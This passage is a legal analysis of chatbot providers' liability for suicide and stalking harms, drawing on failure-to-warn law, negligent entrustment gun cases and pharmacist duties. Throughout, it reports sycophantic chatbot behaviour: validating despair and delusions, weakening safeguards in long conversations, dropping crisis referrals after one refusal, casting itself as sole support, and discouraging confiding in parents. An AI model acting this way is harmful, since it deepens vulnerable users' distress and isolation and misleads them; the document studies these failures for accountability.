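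Chatbot users can also know that they are talking to an AI and miss the consequences. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. People who post about such experiences are not typical users, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that a notice saying "this is an AI" warns users only of the part of the danger they already recognise.

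Sycophancy is harder for users to notice. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its answers higher. People who mistake flattery for good advice have not recognised the danger, so a provider would struggle to argue that it is obvious.

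### What OpenAI knew, and when

The provider must have known, or had reason to know, of a danger before the user was harmed. OpenAI's publications provide different evidence for each of the three dangers it might have had to disclose.

In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI discussed the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on the model. In March 2025, the month before Adam died, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reported a four-week randomised trial that measured loneliness and dependence in 981 people. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists the trial as a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, but those who discussed personal topics tended to become less dependent than those who had open-ended conversations.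 OpenAI therefore knew that dependence was a risk worth studying, but these results did not establish that confiding in a chatbot generally caused it.

The clearest evidence about chatbots agreeing with false or despairing beliefs dates from late April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had validated doubts, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns. Adam had died two weeks before the update, so his parents cannot use this episode to show what OpenAI knew during his lifetime. They could instead cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma and colleagues presented at a machine-learning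 conference in 2024, as evidence that the general tendency was knowable. The families of people who died later, such as Mathias Habib, can rely on OpenAI's statement.

It is less clear when OpenAI learned that safeguards weaken in long conversations. *Helping people when they need it most*, its August 2025 post, acknowledged the problem and gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about this weakness, which suggests it knew before publishing the post but doesn't show how long before. The families will want OpenAI's internal test results to find out.

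OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines on emotional dependence in 97 percent of tests, up from 50 percent, and was more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). OpenAI could cite these figures to argue that by 2026 it had little left to warn about. But in May 2026, a few weeks after Mathias died, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up over time. Mathias's father can argue that the company still considered the problem unsolved.

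### Dangers discovered after release

A seller may learn of a danger only when customers already have the product. Under § 10 of the Restatement (Third), it must then warn them if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller is aware of a substantial danger in the product, or would be if it took reasonable care
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume that they are unaware of the risk
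- it can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

A chatbot provider can show a message to all its account holders the next time they open the app, at almost no cost, whereas a lawn mower maker may have no idea who owns a ten-year-old machine. The provider would therefore struggle to argue that it couldn't reach its users. OpenAI published its August 2025 post on its company blog, but a blog is a poor way to reach a 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork.

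Families may not need § 10. The rule is based on a one-time sale, but a provider supplies its chatbot again whenever someone starts a conversation, often with a newer model. On that view, a company that learns of a danger in August and does not tell a user who starts a conversation in September has failed to warn at the time of supply.

### Sign-up notices and crisis messages

A warning also has to be clear, and the user has to be likely to see it. In *Scott*, the families alleged that one brand's label described the chemical only as a hazard and an irritant. The other brand's bottle carried fuller warnings, but Amazon had allegedly cropped the picture on its website so that customers could not read them before buying.

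A provider could put its warning in a notice at sign-up, which would reach users before they become dependent and might also reach their parents. But a student who opens an account for help with geometry has little reason to think about emotional dependence, and may have forgotten the notice six months later.

A crisis message appears at a more useful moment but usually contains different information. Users who see a helpline number learn where to get help with a danger in their own lives, but not that the chatbot may agree with their despair or that its safeguards may be weakening. A provider could therefore show the number many times without disclosing any danger of its product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help. That may show that OpenAI took some care, but it doesn't answer the claim that the company failed to warn him about ChatGPT.

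Referrals are even weaker warnings if the rest of the conversation contradicts them. The Raines allege that the referrals gave "a false impression of safety" while ChatGPT went on talking with suicidal users. They can compare their case to *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), in which the California Supreme Court let a jury find a drug company negligent because its vigorous marketing had undercut its printed warnings to doctors. A chatbot that gives out a helpline number and then says it is wise not to confide in a parent undercuts its referral more directly. The referrals could still help OpenAI on causation, because a jury might decide that Adam knew where to find help and would have ignored any other warning too.

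### Would a warning have made a difference?

A failure to warn leads to liability only if an adequate warning would probably have prevented the harm. Many states apply a heeding presumption, under which the jury assumes the user would have followed the warning unless the defendant produces evidence otherwise. Plaintiffs in California cannot count on this presumption, because federal judges applying the state's law have declined to use it.

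The Raines say a warning would have made Adam more sceptical of ChatGPT and let his parents monitor or stop his use of it. The claim about his parents is easier to prove because they can testify about what they would have done and were not under the chatbot's influence. OpenAI can reply that almost any grieving parent would sincerely say the same, and that many parents would ignore a general notice about a homework tool.

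Researchers have run few experiments on whether warnings change what chatbot users do. The largest, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation stating either that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

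The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation on each measure. But no label reliably changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results do not rule out a small benefit. For the strongest label, the 95 percent confidence interval for how right participants felt ran from a fall of 0.20 standard deviations to a rise of 0.02. The experiment tested one short conversation about a quarrel, so it is only indirect evidence about months of conversations with someone in despair.

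Smaller studies give similar results. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems such as flattery and overconfidence as they occurred. After two weeks, nearly all reported greater awareness of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in their behaviour. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice with various disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whatever the disclaimer.

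Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could even harm them. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more and become more attached. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to test this hypothesis.

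These findings weaken the families' warning claims, since a provider can argue that a warning would not have changed what the user did. But they make it harder for a provider to defend a dangerous design by pointing to its disclaimers. Under the commentary to § 2 of the Restatement (Third), a seller that can reasonably remove a risk through a safer design generally must do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the risk in place.

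The evidence on crisis messages is thinner, and much of it concerns what chatbots do rather than how people respond. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 simulated conversations. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot initially recommended help, almost always in its first reply, but their responses to refusals differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, though it kept asking about the user's safety. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals but rarely asked about safety.

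Chatbots that dropped the subject sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, and families say providers should warn users about this kind of reliance. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one dropped the subject earlier. They tested the models without the safeguards that consumer apps may add, so ChatGPT's users might see different behaviour. Still, a provider whose chatbot drops the subject after one refusal can hardly claim that it is technically impossible for the chatbot to keep raising it.

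Repeating the referral may not help either. Only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, quotes one person who was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and who then went to sleep. Many other respondents went on to seek professional help, find support from peers or use a coping strategy, but the study relied on their own accounts, so it cannot show whether the chatbot's messages led them to.

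In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey about emotional support from chatbots, participants ranked six replies to someone who says they are thinking of suicide. They preferred a reply that acknowledged the person before giving crisis resources. They disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22 percent ranked first and 25 percent ranked last. Support for escalation was weakest among participants at greatest risk, so a provider that designs its crisis messages around users' preferences may give high-risk users the least help.

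## Negligent entrustment and the firearm dealer

When a warning is unlikely to change what a customer does, a plaintiff can argue that the seller should never have supplied the product to that customer, a claim called negligent entrustment. Courts developed it mainly in cases about people who gave guns to children or lent cars to drunk drivers. In 2026, at least two suits against OpenAI included this claim.

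### What section 390 requires

The usual statement of the rule is section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A supplier is liable if

- it supplies a chattel for another person to use,
- that person is likely, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm,
- the supplier knows or has reason to know this, and
- the use physically harms that person, or someone else whom the supplier should have expected it to endanger.

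Negligent entrustment does not require the chattel to be defective. A supplier can be negligent for giving a working rifle to a drunk man who is angry with his wife. Entrustment could therefore help a family suing a provider that relies on *Gilead*. Groban doubted that a manufacturer's duty extends beyond supplying a product without defects, but suppliers have long had a duty not to entrust even sound products to dangerous users.

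Justice Anstead (1997), in *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation*, quotes an official comment to the Restatement that applies the rule to sellers, lenders and donors. Under another comment, a supplier may have reason to know of the danger because the recipient belongs to a group that is notoriously unable to use the thing safely, lacks training, or has behaved dangerously before. A capable person may also have "a propensity or fixed purpose to misuse it", which could describe a competent adult planning suicide.

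### Two drunk buyers

In August 1978, Robert Fleming walked into Walt Failor's gun shop in Washington state after drinking for most of the previous 24 hours. He asked to see a rifle for his son, agreed to buy it and handed over a credit card. Failor put the rifle and ammunition on the counter, started the paperwork and turned away to check the card by phone. Fleming took the rifle and ammunition, walked back to a tavern half a block away and killed his estranged wife, Phoebe.

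In *Bernethy v. Walt Failor's, Inc.* (1982), Failor argued that Fleming had stolen the rifle and that a shop owes no duty to prevent a murder. Justice Dimmick of the Washington Supreme Court adopted section 390 and sent the case to trial. The sale was almost complete and Failor had left the rifle within Fleming's reach, so a jury could find that he had breached his duty. It could also find that Fleming's crime was foreseeable. Much depended on how drunk Fleming had looked. He remembered staggering in and leaning on the counter for support, while Failor said he noticed only a slight smell of alcohol.

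In *Kitchen*, Thomas Knapp bought a rifle at a K-Mart in Florida in December 1987 after drinking, by his own account, a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer. The best evidence that the clerk could have noticed he was drunk was his handwriting on the federal firearms form, which was so illegible that the clerk filled out another form and had Knapp initial the answers. Knapp then shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, leaving her quadriplegic. The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk, but the jury awarded Kitchen about $12.6 million. An appeals court reversed because no statute prohibited selling a gun to a drunk adult. Justice Anstead, writing for the Florida Supreme Court, held that the seller's duty did not depend on such a statute.

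He distinguished a Michigan case in which the buyer had taken ammunition from a self-service shelf. Opening a chatbot account is similar because no employee watches. But after several months of conversation, the provider's systems may hold far more evidence of the user's condition than K-Mart's clerk could have gathered in a few minutes.

K-Mart also had a policy against selling guns to drunk customers, which Anstead took as a sign that the company recognised the danger. However, the appeals court had objected to a jury instruction that breaking the policy was evidence of negligence, and the Florida Supreme Court left that part of the ruling unchanged. Plaintiffs who rely on a chatbot provider's published rules may meet the same objection. Such rules help show what the provider considered dangerous, but companies would have reason to write weaker ones if every breach counted against them.

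### A mother's phone call

On 25 June 2012 Janet Delana phoned a gun and pawn shop in Missouri and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She told him that Weathers was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun there the month before, and had then attempted suicide. She gave him Weathers's full name, date of birth and social security number, and predicted that Weathers would come back when her disability payment arrived. Two days later the manager sold Weathers a gun, and within an hour she had killed her father.

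Weathers had passed the required background check, and one of the men Delana sued testified that he had told his staff never to refuse a sale to anyone who passed. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of Missouri held that Delana could pursue her entrustment claim. The manager recognised Weathers and remembered that she seemed a little nervous, which would have been weak evidence on its own. But he had learned specific facts about her from the phone call before she came in, including some that the background check had evidently missed.

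The trial court had ruled against her on this claim, concluding that Missouri law does not allow entrustment claims against sellers. A Missouri appeals court had said the same in an earlier case about firearms accessories, relying on two decisions about cars. The courts in those two cases reasoned that a seller gives up the car permanently and so has not entrusted it to anyone. The Supreme Court of Missouri rejected this because section 390 depends on what the supplier knew, regardless of whether it sold, leased or lent the thing. A chatbot provider would therefore gain little by pointing out that its users buy a subscription and never own the software.

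### An illegal sale to a buyer who seemed well

In July 1997, 18-year-old Aaron Rains died by suicide in Tennessee soon after buying handgun ammunition from a shop called Bend of the River. Federal law required buyers of that ammunition to be at least 21. A clerk at another store had just told him so, but Bend of the River did not ask for proof of his age. His parents sued. In *Bobby Wayne Rains, et al. v. Bend of the River, et al* (2003), Judge Koch of the Tennessee Court of Appeals ruled for the shop without a trial.

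Koch held that whether a seller should have foreseen a buyer's use of a purchase for suicide depends on how the buyer behaved during the sale. Nothing suggested that Rains had behaved unusually, and the illegality of the sale did not by itself make his suicide foreseeable. A shop that sells ammunition to someone underage should expect accidents by a buyer too young to appreciate the danger, but Koch did not think it should expect suicide without some sign from the buyer.

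The parents also offered statistics about guns and suicide. Koch doubted their source and noted that they did not break the suicides down by age. According to figures he cited, Tennessee's firearm suicide rate in 2000 was 11.3 per 100,000 among people aged 19 or over and 1.8 among younger people. Even the higher rate is about one person in 8,850 each year. A shop that knows this rate has general knowledge that guns are used in suicides, but can infer almost nothing from it about a particular customer.

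A provider could cite *Rains* whenever a user seemed well to everyone around them. But Koch also reasoned that he had no basis to expect the shop to foresee what the young man's own family had not. That comparison may work against a chatbot provider, because users sometimes tell a chatbot what they are hiding from their parents. Adam Raine, for example, allegedly told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts.

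### The checks that federal law requires

Federal law requires a licensed gun dealer to have the buyer fill out a form and show identification, and to submit the buyer's details to a national background check system. The law prohibits several groups from having guns, including people with felony convictions, unlawful drug users and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. If the check is unfinished after three business days, the dealer may generally go ahead with the sale.

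A dealer must also act on what it learns for itself. One provision, quoted in a Missouri Courts opinion, makes it a crime to sell ammunition to someone the seller knows or has "reasonable cause to believe" belongs to a prohibited group. The same applies to guns. A clean background check therefore does not protect a dealer who sells a rifle to a customer who has mentioned a felony conviction.

The check also fails if a person with a clean record buys the gun for someone else, which dealers call a straw purchase. The form requires buyers to state that they are the real buyer. Dealers are supposed to notice signs that they aren't, such as a companion who picks out the gun, answers the clerk's questions or provides the money. In *Shirley v. Glass*, a mother sued a gun shop over her son's death after an alleged straw purchase there. The Kansas Supreme Court explained that negligent entrustment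 comes from the common law, so a plaintiff doesn't need a statute that creates a right to sue.

These statutes still help gun plaintiffs because they specify some of what a careful dealer does. Chatbot plaintiffs have no comparable list. No federal law requires a provider to check adults' criminal or psychiatric history before giving them an account, and such a requirement would be hard to defend for a tool that most people use for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

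### Why gun plaintiffs rely on entrustment

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which prohibits most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over the criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. Its stated purpose was to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by other people. Delana argued that this wording preserved her ordinary negligence claim because it concerned the shop's own carelessness. The Supreme Court of Missouri disagreed and dismissed that claim. Her entrustment claim, based on the same phone call, survived because PLCAA makes an exception for such claims.

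PLCAA's definition of entrustment covers a seller that "knows, or reasonably should know" that the buyer is likely to use the gun dangerously. This sounds broader than section 390's "reason to know". But PLCAA creates no right to sue, so the plaintiff also needs a valid claim under state law. States can add their own immunity. Tennessee did so in 2023, though Giffords' *Immunity Statutes in Tennessee* reports that it kept an exception for negligent entrustment.

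PLCAA also allows suits against a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used both exceptions. They first argued that supplying a military-style rifle to the civilian market was itself negligent entrustment. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected this because the killer's mother had bought the rifle, and the families had not alleged that the companies had reason to expect danger from her or her son. But the court let them pursue a claim that advertisements promoting the rifle for combat-style attacks had violated the state's unfair trade practices law. The families later settled for $73 million.

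The United States Supreme Court considered the exception for broken laws in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun companies had aided illegal sales to traffickers by continuing to supply dealers they knew were making such sales. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that these allegations were not enough. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the companies had assisted. To aid a crime, a company has to take part in it and want it to succeed, and Mexico had mostly described companies that knew of a problem and did too little about it.

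Kagan's reasoning would help OpenAI most against the Shamblins, who rely on a California law against deliberately aiding suicide. It is much less relevant to ordinary negligence, which does not require the defendant to want anyone harmed. *Soto* is the better precedent for a provider on entrustment, because the Connecticut court held that general knowledge about customers could not replace knowledge about the people who had the rifle. But *Soto* also shows why a state might prefer a claim about marketing, which does not depend on what the company knew about any one customer.

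PLCAA does not cover chatbots, so the families of chatbot users can claim ordinary negligence as well as negligent entrustment. They therefore need the entrustment claim less than Delana did. Its main advantage for them is that it concerns a provider's decision about a particular account and does not require a defect in the chatbot.

### Is access to a chatbot a chattel?

ChatGPT runs on its provider's computers, and a user receives only access to it. A court that reads section 390 literally could dismiss an entrustment claim for that reason alone. Even a judge who agrees with Conway that an app's design can be a product might find that letting a user log in does not supply them with a movable object.

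Plaintiffs can answer that the rule exists because some people can decide who uses a dangerous thing. A provider has more of this control than someone who lends a car, since it can end the user's access in a second. Florida's courts have already looked past formal ownership. In a case that Anstead discusses, a bystander was liable for negligent entrustment after he handed a man in a fistfight the man's own gun.

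Section 308 of the same Restatement may suit chatbots better. Under it, a defendant is negligent if it lets another person use "a thing", or engage in an activity, that the defendant controls when it knows or should know that the person is likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. This wording does not require a chattel, and "should know" can oblige the defendant to investigate. However, section 308 covers only danger to other people, so it could help someone whom a ChatGPT user was stalking, but not the parents of a user who died by suicide.

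### When the provider supplies it

A gun shop supplies a rifle once, so an entrustment claim depends on what the clerk had reason to know that day. If a provider supplies a chatbot only when the user opens an account, most entrustment claims will fail. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, when OpenAI had no reason to think he was in danger. By April 2025, OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged 377 of his messages. His parents could use those flags to support an entrustment claim only if OpenAI was still supplying ChatGPT to him that spring.

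There is a good argument that a provider supplies the chatbot anew each time someone uses it, because its computers produce every reply and it can refuse to produce the next one. Section 390 also covers lenders, and a man who lends his neighbour a car every Saturday must reconsider if the neighbour arrives drunk one week. But the car's owner makes a decision each Saturday, whereas a chatbot provider usually makes none when an existing user logs in. A judge might therefore conclude that the complaint is about failing to withdraw something already supplied, which ordinary negligence covers more naturally.

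This problem does not arise when a provider restores a suspended account, because the provider then makes a new decision to supply the chatbot, knowing why it suspended the account.

### What gives a provider reason to know

Justice Whitener decided *Scott* under the general duty of care, but Justice Mungia would also have applied section 390, and Justice Gordon McCloud agreed that the families had stated a claim under it. Amazon never saw the four people in the case, but Mungia wrote that section 390 does not require a supplier to observe a customer's vulnerability directly. The question is whether the supplier knows or should know that the customer is vulnerable and therefore likely to use the product dangerously.

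Mungia is right that a seller can learn about a customer without seeing them. Delana's phone call would have been just as informative if the shop had sold by mail. But his "should know" is broader than the "reason to know" in section 390, and he moved quickly from customers in general to the four who died. He reasoned that people contemplating suicide are vulnerable by definition, and that Amazon had reason to know its purchasers would probably use the chemical dangerously. That inference is plausible only because the chemical allegedly had no household use, so a chatbot provider's reason to know has to come from the account itself.

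Age is the most obvious fact an account might contain, and section 390 mentions youth. In a 1920 case that the Supreme Court of Missouri cites, a seller was liable for supplying dangerous fireworks to two young children. Almost any young child is likely to misuse fireworks, but millions of teenagers use chatbots for homework without harm. A stated age of 16 would therefore matter little by itself. It would matter more if the same user had described several suicide attempts, because the provider would then have evidence of earlier dangerous behaviour by someone who might not appreciate the risk.

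A family could compare an automated flag with Knapp's illegible form, since the seller's ordinary business produced both records. The comparison depends on how often such flags are right and on whether a company has reason to know what its software has detected, whereas K-Mart's clerk had the form in his hand.

Judges may worry that a duty based on flags would force providers to investigate everyone. In *Horne v. Vic Potamkin Chevrolet* (1988), which concerned a car dealer who had seen a buyer drive badly, the Florida Supreme Court doubted that it could limit liability to what a seller learns in "the normal sales routine". Such a limit would be easier to apply to chatbots, because a court could hold a provider responsible for the flags its systems already generate without requiring it to search for users those systems missed.

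### The first entrustment claims against OpenAI

A California complaint filed on 9 April 2026, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), lists negligent entrustment as the first of six claims. The plaintiff alleges that months of conversation with GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. She also alleges that he used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports about her supposed psychological defects and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

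On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account and would not restore it. The next day it told him the deactivation had been a mistake and restored his access. He then sent its safety team several agitated emails, one of which linked to a report about the plaintiff that gave her full name.

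On 13 November she wrote to OpenAI, identifying him as her stalker, describing the reports and asking for a permanent ban. OpenAI answered that her message was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Over the next two months he left her threatening messages. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial.

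If these allegations are true, her message gave OpenAI much the same kind of knowledge that Delana's phone call gave the pawn shop. OpenAI was also better able to check it. The shop's manager could not easily have confirmed what a stranger told him about her daughter, but OpenAI could have compared the plaintiff's account with the user's conversations. Being able to check matters because anyone can make a false report about a former partner, and a provider that banned people on request would give harassers another way to hurt their targets.

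The decision to restore the account in August is harder to judge. OpenAI could argue that the flag was a false alarm, since many of the user's files concerned breathing and suffocation, which software might mistake for research into chemical weapons. The flag also concerned a different danger from stalking. The plaintiff alleges that the employee who restored access had reviewed an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But the evidence for that title is a screenshot from about 25 September, four weeks later, and it doesn't show when the conversation began. The plaintiff has no access to the user's chat logs, so she will need discovery to find out what the employee saw.

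The kind of harm she suffered may also be an obstacle to her entrustment claim. Section 390 covers physical harm, but in that claim she lists severe emotional distress and damage to her reputation and her personal and professional life. Elsewhere in the complaint she describes panic attacks, which a court might or might not count as physical harm. Her separate negligence claim does not depend on section 390's wording, although recovery for emotional distress has its own limits.

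The second suit, filed in a Florida federal court in May 2026, clearly involves physical harm. According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, the family of a man killed in the shooting at Florida State University included negligent entrustment among its claims. The family can cite *Kitchen* as a state precedent that accepts section 390, but that case concerned a gun sold by a clerk who dealt with the buyer in person. The family would have to show what OpenAI had reason to know about the gunman before the attack.

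Both suits are too recent for an appeals court to have decided whether negligent entrustment applies to a chatbot. Other plaintiffs have not made this claim. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, lists claims over design, warnings and unfair business practices, along with negligent undertaking, which means carelessly performing a protective task one has taken on.

### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

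A gun dealer can sell or refuse, and has little influence over what happens afterwards. A chatbot provider could also switch off the chatbot's memory, block certain subjects, ask a trained person to review the account, or suspend the account for a week. The only question in negligent entrustment is whether the provider should have supplied the chatbot to this user, so the doctrine is poorly suited to a case in which the best response was to keep the chatbot available to the user under tighter limits.

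This matters most when the user is suicidal, because cutting off access to a chatbot, unlike refusing to sell a gun, could leave the user worse off. The argument for cutting off access is much stronger when the user is stalking someone, because the user benefits from the chatbot while someone else is in danger.

A gun also does not shape its owner's intentions. K-Mart's rifle made Knapp more dangerous but no angrier with Kitchen. According to the complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, ChatGPT told the user he was a "level 10 in sanity" and portrayed the plaintiff as his abuser. If so, OpenAI did more than supply a tool to a man who was already dangerous, so entrustment describes less of what went wrong. Section 390 assumes that the danger comes from how the recipient uses the thing, and a user who asks for advice and is encouraged to distrust his family has not misused anything. His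 relatives would do better to challenge the chatbot's design or how the provider ran it, because they could then rely on the replies without showing that the provider knew he was likely to misuse it.

The provider's scale weighs in its favour. Failor had one customer to watch at the counter, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a low error rate would lead OpenAI to suspend many harmless ones. But OpenAI had more time. Failor had to judge Fleming within minutes, whereas OpenAI had 11 weeks between restoring the entrepreneur's account and receiving the plaintiff's message, and about two more months before his arrest.

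Refusing to supply someone may also fail to stop them. A buyer turned away by one shop can try another, as Rains did, and a banned user can open a second account, as reportedly happened before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. An entrustment plaintiff must therefore show that refusal would probably have prevented the harm. Delana could point out that her daughter killed within an hour of the sale. It would be harder to prove that a stalker who lost access to ChatGPT in November would not have found another chatbot by December.

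## Pharmacists: what knowing the customer adds to the duty

Unlike a gun dealer, a pharmacist often has a record of the customer's allergies and other medicines, and can ask a question, give a warning or phone the doctor before deciding whether to refuse. A chatbot provider has similar records and options.

### Why pharmacists could leave warnings to the doctor

Traditionally, a pharmacist only had to fill the prescription with the right drug in the right dose. Warning the patient about the drug was the doctor's job. Courts justify this division with the learned intermediary doctrine, which they first developed for drug manufacturers. Under that doctrine, a manufacturer that gives doctors adequate safety information doesn't have to warn patients directly, because the doctor knows both the drug and the patient and can decide what to pass on.

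Courts extended the doctrine to pharmacists partly so that pharmacists would not second-guess every prescription for fear of a lawsuit. They also reasoned that a pharmacist rarely knows a patient's full medical history. An Illinois court thought requiring pharmacists to learn each customer's condition and monitor their drug use would force pharmacists to practise medicine without a licence.

The doctrine can defeat a sympathetic claim. In *Morgan v. Wal-Mart* (Patterson, 2000), a Texas case, parents blamed their son's death on a reaction to a prescription drug. A jury found Wal-Mart negligent for not warning of the drug's dangers, but the appeals court reversed. It held that pharmacists have no general duty to warn of possible adverse reactions, and the parents had not alleged that Wal-Mart knew anything special about their son's medical history. Alabama's highest court has repeatedly applied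 the doctrine to protect pharmacists, according to Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*.

### When the pharmacy's own records show the danger

Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and two other common painkillers. She had told a Wal-Mart pharmacy in Illinois about these allergies on each of about six visits, and its computer held the information. In August 1993 her doctor prescribed a painkiller that was contraindicated for people allergic to aspirin, meaning they should never take it. Wal-Mart filled the prescription without warning her or calling the doctor, and she had a severe allergic reaction. The pharmacy's manager testified that a pharmacist would have had to override the computer to fill the prescription.

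In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy must warn the customer or the doctor if it has information about the customer's allergy and knows that the drug is contraindicated. The usual reasons for protecting pharmacists did not apply, because Wal-Mart needed no medical judgement to pass on what it already knew and could have done so with one phone call. One of its pharmacists said she already made such calls once or twice a month.

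Wal-Mart objected that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies if the answers could make them liable. The court replied that a pharmacy has no other reason to ask, and that customers who answer rely on it to use the information. A chatbot provider could similarly argue that liability based on flags would encourage companies to stop flagging messages. The court's reply applies well to software that looks for signs of self-harm, since that software is meant to detect danger, but less well to a memory feature, which stores personal details mainly to make later replies more useful.

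Nevada's Supreme Court followed *Happel* in a case where the pharmacy had done more. Walgreens' computer flagged Helen Klasch's prescription for an antibiotic because her profile listed an allergy to that class of drug. An employee phoned her, and she reportedly said she had taken the same antibiotic before without trouble. A pharmacist then overrode the flag. Klasch developed a severe skin reaction and died.

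Justice Parraguirre (2011) held in *Klasch v. Walgreen Co* that pharmacists need not warn customers of a drug's general risks, but must take reasonable care to warn the customer or notify the doctor when they know of a risk specific to that customer. He sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the phone call was enough, and whether any carelessness by Walgreens had caused the customer's death, given that her doctor had known of the possible allergy and prescribed the drug anyway.

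A provider that responds to a flag by asking the user a question will be just as unsure how far to trust the answer. Klasch knew better than Walgreens how she had reacted to the drug in the past, so believing her was at least understandable. Someone in a mental health crisis may be a much poorer judge of their own safety, and may have reasons to hide the danger.

### The limits of the pharmacist's duty

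Illinois courts have kept the duty in *Happel* narrow. HarrisMartin's *Pharmacies Not Liable for Failure to Warn Patient* (2016) describes a suit over a patient's death, which claimed that two pharmacies should have warned him that his methadone prescription was excessive. The pharmacies had access to his prescription history, but the appeals court held that they had no duty to monitor it for unusually large or frequent prescriptions. Wilson Elser's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn* reports that in a later case, about a drug taken for too long, the court saw no reason to distinguish an excessive duration from an excessive dose. Unlike an allergy warning, a warning about quantity would require the pharmacist to make a medical judgement, because a quantity that harms one patient may be right for another.

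OpenAI could cite these cases to argue that storing a user's messages does not oblige it to search them for danger. But the pharmacists only filled prescriptions and left medical judgement to the doctors who wrote them. A provider whose chatbot gives individual medical advice can hardly claim to have done the same.

*Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy*, a Massachusetts case decided the same spring as *Happel*, also helps families (Drug Topics, *Two high courts uphold pharmacists' duty to warn*, 2002). The pharmacy had given a patient a list of side effects that omitted a serious one. The court held that if the patient could reasonably take the list to be complete, the pharmacy had to provide a complete warning. A pharmacist with no duty to give medical information can therefore take on that duty by volunteering information. By the same reasoning, a provider may owe more care if its chatbot reassures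 a user about a symptom than if the chatbot declines to interpret the symptom.

The pharmacist's duty generally protects the customer, not people the customer may injure. In *Sanchez v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), a woman driving under the influence of prescription drugs hit two men beside a Nevada highway, killing one and injuring the other. The year before the crash, a state task force had written to pharmacies about the large quantity of painkillers she was obtaining. The Nevada Supreme Court nevertheless held that the pharmacies owed no duty to unidentified members of the public. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* can distinguish *Sanchez* because she had told OpenAI who she was and whom she feared.

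### Red flags and the duty to refuse

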